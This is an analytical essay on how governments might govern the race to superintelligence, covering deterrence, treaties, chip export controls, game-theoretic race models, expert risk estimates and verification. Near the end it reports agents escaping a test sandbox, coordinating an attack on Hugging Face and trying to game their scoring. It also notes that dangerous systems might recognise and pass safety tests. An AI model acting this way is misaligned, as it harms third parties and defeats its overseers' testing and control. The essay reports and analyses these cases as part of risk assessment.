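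When more states are able to sabotage AI projects, a bid for dominance is less likely to succeed, but states are more likely to attack a harmless project by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that five states watch a project and each independently has a 50 percent chance of stopping a real bid. The bid then has only about a 3 percent chance of getting past all of them. But if each state also has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one will attack it. The most nervous government could therefore end up deciding what everyone else may build.

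Countries with weak AI programmes might be especially nervous. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They want several countries to join talks about red lines, and shared inspections could reduce false alarms. But a government with little AI of its own would give up few benefits by stopping everyone else, so it might want a much lower limit on AI than the United States or China would.

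### A path to a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. They point out that armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger the moratorium, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. They also think states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force.

This is a good argument against a promise with no inspections, but a weaker one against Scher and colleagues' draft, which has inspections and a threat of force. The main difference from MAIM is that Scher and colleagues would write the rules first and use the threat to enforce them, whereas MAIM starts with the threat, which gives states a reason to negotiate rules.

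Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". Governments will not readily let foreign inspectors into their data centres without a reason, but a government that fears sabotage could use inspections to show that it is not making a bid for dominance. Inspectors can also check whether it is keeping to agreed limits. Over time, verification could replace much of the espionage and sabotage between states.

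MAIM could also serve as a fallback if treaty talks failed or a member withdrew, because states could still threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. If an earlier treaty had limited chips, this threat would be more effective, since a cheater would need longer to build superintelligence.

The weakest step on this path is the assumption that fear will lead to openness. Inspections reassure a rival only if it believes it is seeing everything, and they may also show it which sites to attack. A frightened government might prefer to hide its data centres, and critics of MAIM argue that the threat of sabotage could provoke the dangerous behaviour it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an opaque, fortified race would be worse. They are probably right, but this does not show that threats will make governments more open.

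Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They expect states to accept more transparency to get the benefits of more capable AI. If MIRI is right that alignment will take generations, the standoff might end long before anyone could build superintelligence safely.

### Alexandr Wang's warning

Wang's public message has changed since early 2025. The day after attending President Trump's inauguration that January, he told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two months later, in the paper he co-wrote proposing MAIM, he favoured American competitiveness but warned against a bid for total dominance. That June, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and gave him a central role in its AI work.

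On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who claimed to have used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that users of Lean, a programming language that checks proofs mechanically, confirmed that the proof establishes the original statement, but that nobody yet understands why it is true.

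Wang reasons that AI research demands much less intellect than solving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him listing the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Those gaps could still be large. A computer can check a proof step by step, but researchers often have to run an expensive experiment to learn whether a new training method works.

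He fears what he and his co-authors described in 2025. He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. But he objects to the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left, and he says society should not accept a "handover" to AI.

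The 2025 paper relied on states to prevent this, whereas Wang now asks the whole AI industry to change course. CzechCrunch notes that his essay does not specify what laboratories should do differently or how Meta will act. The next day, Wang said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety. He also mentioned that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called for all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of having AI improve itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

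Zuckerberg's call resembles the line that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between ordinary AI services and destabilising projects. Meta would also probably give up less than the leading companies, because its Muse models trail theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A foreign government would have little reason to trust Meta's account of how it uses its chips. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects this year, largely on AI infrastructure. If Wang's laboratory used that hardware to start a recursion, it would cross the main red line of the strategy he helped to write.

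## The case for staying ahead without binding limits

A treaty, a slowdown or the threat of sabotage would each hold American companies back at some point. The Trump administration wants them to keep going. "Whoever wins AI, wins," the president said in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His officials accept some restraint. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing models before release. But the administration rejects a rule that would make American laboratories slow down while they are ahead.

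### A lead as a defence

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles the administration's dealings with China on AI. On 20 November, just back from the summit in Shenzhen, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computers (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He was blunter in September, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

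A lead could protect people from cyberattacks, for example. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also good at finding the flaws that need fixing. If American defenders get such a model seven months before hostile hackers do, they have seven months to fix what it finds. Bessent also sees the lead as bargaining power. In May he said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

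A head start helps only the people who act on it, and a hospital running old software may need more than seven months to do so. A lead over China also doesn't protect anyone from American models, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July.

American advances may also leak to China. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee that Chinese developers distil American models, and that he called distilling a polite word for stealing. At the same hearing he called for more open-source AI to stop a few large laboratories from dominating the field, but anyone in China could download an American open model. The policy therefore depends heavily on chips, which are harder to copy.

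### Withholding the chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In late 2024 it extended the restrictions to 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*.

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a larger strategy around such controls, in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI while slowing its rivals. Scher and colleagues cite the essay as an example of a plan to "race ahead while slowing opponents". President Biden's last major chip rule, in January 2025, took a similar approach. It exempted certain allies and aimed to keep the best technology from adversaries, though Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial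 intelligence* (2025)). The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Amodei now wants a slowdown as well as a lead.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally scrapped Biden's rule and issued a new one, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American-owned and the required monthly reports are filed. The new rule resembles Amodei's coalition less than Biden's did, because it favours American companies rather than a group of allies.

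The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. But the rule still leaves room for substantial training. Its threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, inspections would begin at about a fiftieth of that number.

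Enforcement of US chip export controls has been poor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the new rule on AI chip exports the "first good-faith effort" to close loopholes in a year and a half, but the Commerce Department, which has to enforce it, had resisted issuing it (Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China. The companies may have used smuggled chips or rented chips in another country.

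China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. The controls may be giving China another reason to catch up in the area where the American lead is largest.

### If only the cautious stop

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could make AI more dangerous. Development might continue in secret or move to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". If a pause exempted national security, the work might shift from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. An international agreement could fail in the same way if one member cheated while the others stopped.

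In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no country that understood the danger would want to rush ahead. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. Their argument works if every leader with enough chips is persuaded, but a leader who thought alignment was easy would see everyone else's pause as an opportunity.

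David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would let the companies decide whether to slow down. He wrote that they should do so if their unreleased models are frightening enough, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they already have a selfish reason to be careful, since a company whose product enabled a very damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims.

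Liability is a real incentive, but only to prevent harm that a company could pay for. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026)). Sacks's advice also has the problem his side sees in an American pause, because a careful company that slows down alone loses its place to a less careful one.

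### What a halt would cost

Amodei's 2024 essay also imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*. On that assumption, a world that halted AI development for ten years would end the decade ninety years of progress behind where it could have been. The loss would shrink once development resumed, because the same discoveries would then arrive about nine years late.

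A halt would probably set medicine back less than this. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows AI built for drug discovery and diagnosis, and Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials before they can save many lives. But Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI abilities and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Bostrom adds that a pause could bring a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have.

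In Bostrom's simplest estimate, a risk of extinction of up to 97 percent is worth taking for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. This assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, but most people are less patient. If someone has a constant yearly chance of dying *m* and discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, their remaining life is worth 1/(*m* + *r*) years. At 3 percent, the medium rate in Bostrom's paper, the 40 years that people have left today are worth 18.2 years and the 1,400 are worth only 32.6. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk is below about 44 percent, or 72 percent if life afterwards would be twice as good. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on not discounting the future, although even 44 percent is far above the 10 percent on which Scher and colleagues base their case. Bostrom recommends not fixating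 on the specific numbers.

A later model in the same paper offers more support for staying ahead. Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once researchers have an AGI to study instead of weaker predecessors. The risk would fall very quickly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI fast and then wait months or a few years before releasing it.

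Only a developer with a lead can wait that long without falling behind. Seven to nine months would cover the first burst of safety work and part of the second. This may be the best use anyone has suggested for the American lead, but it requires the leader to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest, and without binding limits nobody could force it to. The plan also requires tests that work. In Bostrom's model, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time, but a dangerous system that recognised the tests might pass them all.

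Waiting also does more harm to the old and the sick, who might die before a cure arrives, than to the young and healthy. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it tends to reduce the total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with those threats.

Häggström is appalled that Bostrom's calculation leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. That demand is reasonable, but a halt would also impose a gamble on people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived.

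### Banning something that does not exist

Some critics think the danger is imaginary. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, treats runaway AI as a familiar science-fiction story, though it supports a thoughtful regulatory framework for advanced AI. Its subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, this is wrong, since the Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there.

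Superintelligence is harder to define than a nuclear weapon, and treaty inspectors need something to measure. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's earlier work, objects that he predicts machines will keep improving their own intelligence but never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could measure. Scher and colleagues would measure computation instead. Their limit would stop companies from training new models as large as GPT-4, which millions of people have used without catastrophe, so it would block many models that could be built in order to prevent one that does not exist.

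But the danger is just as real without a definition. People did not need to measure the intelligence of OpenAI's agents to see that they had attacked a company.

Someone can oppose a ban and still expect superintelligence within decades. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, sees an 80 to 90 percent chance of it within 20 years, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin. But he doubts that it would be a godlike machine able to do anything instantly, and he considers most proposals for governing it premature. He prefers several layers of technical defences and private standard-setting bodies, because heavy regulation could lock in bad rules. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition, Ball objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence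 For Now*.

### Watching chips and people

Monitoring would probably be the most unpleasant part of a halt. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world in a totalitarian direction. The longer the halt lasted, the more there might be to control. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a rule that initially covered clusters of 16 H100s would have to cover a single chip within three years to be equally strict. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable. They want to restrict research partly to avoid this, but that would mean monitoring researchers instead.

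Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that an unregulated race is a much greater threat to freedom, because it could give the few owners of an obedient superintelligence permanent power with little public oversight. Many of the powers would not be new, since the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. They suggest limiting the powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries.

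This is a good reply to anyone who wants a race with no rules, but it does not show that a halt would be safer for freedom than development under audits and liability law. It also assumes a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI doubts anyone can build. If MIRI is right, no tyrant would get an obedient superintelligence, so the risk of extinction has to justify the surveillance.

Scher and colleagues also don't explain who would stop a government from misusing the system. The history of American surveillance offers examples of abuse as well as restraint, and China has no independent court that could enforce the safeguards. Both governments could also keep using today's AI to watch their citizens during the halt.

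A halt could concentrate economic power too. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models says that whoever has the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze begins will dominate the market. He estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the leaders (New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026)). Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers that are behind could not legally train a new model to catch up.

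Staying ahead also requires some surveillance. Under the November export rule, chip suppliers must keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, including checks on who ultimately owns those customers. The rule applies to companies, not individual researchers, so it is far less intrusive than a halt. But if Chinese developers keep finding ways around it, the US government will have to monitor more of the world's data centres or let the lead shrink.

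## Is the race worth winning?

People who want to win the race to superintelligence and people who want to stop it usually disagree first about how likely it is that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent, which would make winning worthless. Treasury Secretary Bessent talks as if the main danger were China pulling ahead, which makes sense only if the winner would probably stay in control. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent falls between these two positions.

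In that middle range, a government's best choice also depends on its rival. It might be willing to stop if its rival did too, but race otherwise. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, can help work out how much risk would change a government's mind, but not how large the risk is.

### How competition erodes precautions

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution *p* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster.

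A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own skill or any other team's. If a team lowers its precautions by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, where *µ* is the highest possible skill. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *p* × *e*, so the team gains ε*pe*/*µ*. But the change also adds ε to the chance of a disaster if the team wins. With *n* equal teams, it wins with probability 1/*n*, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *p* = *µ*/(*en*), so all the teams settle there, or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

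The risks below come from their formulas with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, so skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won. This doesn't hold when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than precautions, because then only unskilled teams take big risks, and they rarely beat many rivals. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. With five teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own, halving enmity cuts that risk from 60 percent to 20 percent.

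More surprisingly, it can be dangerous for teams to know where they stand in the race. A leading team that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. A team that doesn't know its position has less reason to do so, because it would be accepting a definite danger for an uncertain gain. This seems to count against any treaty that relies on openness.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the opposite. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's version is closer to an industry that releases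 new AI models every few months, but Armstrong and colleagues' warning could still apply to a final sprint that leaves no time for a response.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a delay, which MIRI says is impossible with today's methods. No team in their model can choose not to build the AI, which is the choice governments are arguing about.

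### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) do consider that choice in *The Manhattan Trap*. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous for the states in it.

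Racing to superintelligence could start a war, because rivals would have the motives that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for attacking the project. Rivals that did not understand superintelligence would have no such motives, but they would not be racing either. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety work.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave engineers very little time to develop new ways to control the system. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat its owner's army.

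Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, because it would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it. In a race, they would also have built it quickly and in secret, with no public say in its purpose.

This is a strong reply to people who want superintelligence for military dominance, but a weaker one to people who expect AI to improve gradually and want the United States to keep a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish keeping such a lead from racing to superintelligence.

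They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but one of their examples shows why it matters. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it holds back. It considers both outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build the superintelligence. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, the same government would rather hold back.

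Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both held back, but neither wants to do so alone. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is even a one in nine chance that its rival will. That supports their claim that verification need not be close to perfect, but the one in nine threshold depends on the payoffs they chose.

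### Three versions of the race

The same race can require very different treaties, depending on the payoffs and risks. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two states values winning at 100, losing at −50, a catastrophe at −1,000 and mutual restraint at 0. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if one state races and *s* the chance if both do. Competition erodes precautions, so *s* is higher than *r*.

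- A state that races alone expects 100 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, or 100 − 1,100*r*.
- A state that holds back while its rival races expects −50 × (1 − *r*) − 1,000*r*, or −50 − 950*r*.
- If both race, each has an even chance of 100 or −50, which averages 25, so each expects 25 × (1 − *s*) − 1,000*s*, or 25 − 1,025*s*.

| | *r* = 5%, *s* = 8% | *r* = 10%, *s* = 15% | *r* = 10%, *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
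| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing alone | 45 | −10 | −10 |
| Holding back alone | −97.5 | −145 | −145 |
| Both race | −57 | −128.75 | −180 |

At 5 and 8 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does. A state gets 45 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −57 instead of −97.5 if the rival races. So both race and get −57, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would need penalties as well as inspections, because each state could gain 45 by cheating. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 90, almost as much as winning is worth.

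At 10 and 15 percent, racing alone is a losing bet, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If the rival races, the state will also race, because racing yields −128.75 and holding back yields −145. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A treaty would have to make each state confident that the other will hold back, but it would not have to punish anyone. On these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is at least 62 percent sure that its rival will, compared with 11 percent on Katzke and Futerman's numbers. Two governments that expect the worst of each other would struggle to reach 62 percent without good inspections.

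At 10 and 20 percent, holding back is better whatever the rival does, since −145 is better than −180. A government that believed these numbers would stop racing even without a treaty. It would still want one, because a rival that disagreed about the risk might race and leave it with −145. The treaty's main purpose would be to persuade or restrain that rival.

A worse case also arises at *r* = 5 percent and *s* = 15 percent, where each state wants to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races. Each would then try to convince the other that it will race no matter what, as in a game of chicken. A treaty would again need penalties, and they would have to be in place before either side committed to racing.

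More realistic models produce similar patterns. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so firms that also cared about the victims would slow down sooner. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

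In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) compare the advantage of being first with the shared risk of going fast. They find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the advantage is larger and a coordination game when the risk is larger. Holding back alone never makes sense in their basic model, because one reckless country creates as much danger as two. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one, so the case for stopping alone depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

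### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimates of the risk come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, in December 2024, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10 percent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent.

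With a response rate that low, the people who answered might be more or less worried than those who didn't. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The researchers gave 2042 as the year when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. Answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording.

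A bigger problem is that the survey did not measure *r* or *s*. Its question covers every kind of future AI, whoever builds it and however carefully, and the answers account for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. For example, someone who saw no danger without superintelligence, and who thought it had a 50 percent chance of being built and a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if it was, would answer 10 percent. The survey also did not measure how much danger a race adds, which determines whether a state should hold back alone.

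In another survey, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk when asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, though a larger group mentioned control or alignment, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Some of the others could still see a 10 percent chance of disaster but worry more about how people use AI today. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but people with very different estimates of the risk could support that policy.

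People who have worked in the laboratories often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent (Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)). In a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives no number but sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026)).

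Among the heads of the companies, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, Sam Altman says it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "probably non-negligible". These are personal opinions and may be biased in either direction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, says executives choose their words to sound sensible in public and express more fear in private (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). But executives may also overstate the risk, because a frightening product can sound impressive. A company's formal assessment of a particular model would be more careful, but it would only cover whether that model is dangerous with its current safeguards.

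The closest thing to direct evidence is how AI systems have behaved so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, SMARTmania reports. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it. OpenAI's researchers did not know about the attack during the test, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*.

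The breach makes it harder to argue that AI systems only do what people tell them to. Hundreds of agents pursued a high score in ways nobody had authorised, much as MIRI would expect. But they were after a test result rather than power, and better isolation might have stopped them. The incidents also do not show how often such breaches happen, which would require knowing how many comparable tests ended without trouble.

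None of this evidence measures the risk from superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so there is no record of failures to count, as there is for aircraft, and today's models may be a poor guide to systems able to hide their goals or defeat any attempt to stop them. The risk also depends on how much care the builders take. Hinton says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", although he thinks a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is not unreasonable. The evidence makes a figure close to zero hard to defend, but it cannot distinguish 5 percent from 10, a difference large enough to change which game describes the race.

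### What leaders would have to believe

Since nobody can measure the risk, leaders will act on what they believe. A leader will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma only if they think racing alone is a good bet. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, shows that whether it is a good bet depends only on the chance of catastrophe and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Racing alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of 10 percent if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. In the example above it is 10 times as bad, so the threshold is about 9.1 percent.

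This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, so Bessent's fear of China pulling ahead is no reason to race against a China that is reliably holding back. To justify racing in that case, he would have to believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely or that winning is enormously valuable. Some leaders might value winning that much because they hope for the very long lives in Bostrom's model.

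Fear of losing matters a lot when the rival *is* racing. In the example, with *r* at 10 percent, a state should hold back alone if *s* is above about 17 percent. If losing were worth −500 instead of −50, the threshold would be about 44 percent. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, as Katzke and Futerman assume, a state facing a racing rival would always race. So a leader would hold back alone only if they believed that a second racer adds a lot of danger and that life under a rival's superintelligence would be bearable. Few officials in Washington or Beijing are likely to believe both.

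An assurance game seems the more realistic hope, but both governments have to believe they are in one. Suppose Washington estimates *r* at 10 percent and Beijing at 5 percent. Washington would hold back if Beijing did, but Beijing would race anyway. Knowing this, Washington would race too.

The country that is behind may also need more convincing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, in which a "pause" means continuing with maximum safety. When the winner takes everything and the two states are level, the paper's formulas imply that each will pause if the other does, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state has a lead that gives it a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, this threshold falls to 0.4 for the leader and rises to 2.8 for the state behind,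 which has more to gain by cutting corners. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the 15 percent estimate is based on surveys like those above. However, the asymmetry does not depend on the exact risk. It suggests that China would have to fear superintelligence more than the United States does before it would agree to stop.

Some advisers to American leaders are already worried. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), an Institute for Security and Technology survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, found that most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. The views of China's leaders are harder to judge. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but American officials would need much better evidence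 than a speech to conclude that he would rather stop the race than win it.

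## Can compliance be verified, and for how long?

Inspections could give American officials better evidence than a speech. To confirm that China had stopped, inspectors would have to learn where its AI chips were, what they were computing, and whether anyone was doing banned research. China would need the same assurance about the United States.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways for a state to cheat with chips. It could hide a data centre, do secret work in a declared one, lie about the work it declared, or openly declare something forbidden and hope nobody notices. Inspectors have to guard against all four, because a cheating state will choose the method they are least likely to detect. If they would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the state would hide a data centre and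 face a 30 percent risk of being caught.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that record data traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and spying. If each layer independently caught a violation half the time, all six would miss one violation in 64. Real layers would not be fully independent, because employees loyal enough not to report a secret project would probably also lie about it in an interview.

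The six verification layers are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Scher and colleagues' draft would require states to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is much harder to check.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than trying to find secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so several small data centres can do the work of a large one. The supply chain is more concentrated. Two or three companies make most high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips contain in unusually large amounts, so inspectors could track the memory as well as the chips.

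Investigators could immediately start comparing sales records with owners' declarations. Baker and colleagues would go further and check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. That would work well for new chips, but for chips already sold, inspectors would have to reconstruct who bought them and where they went, which would be difficult for smuggled chips because reliable records are lacking.

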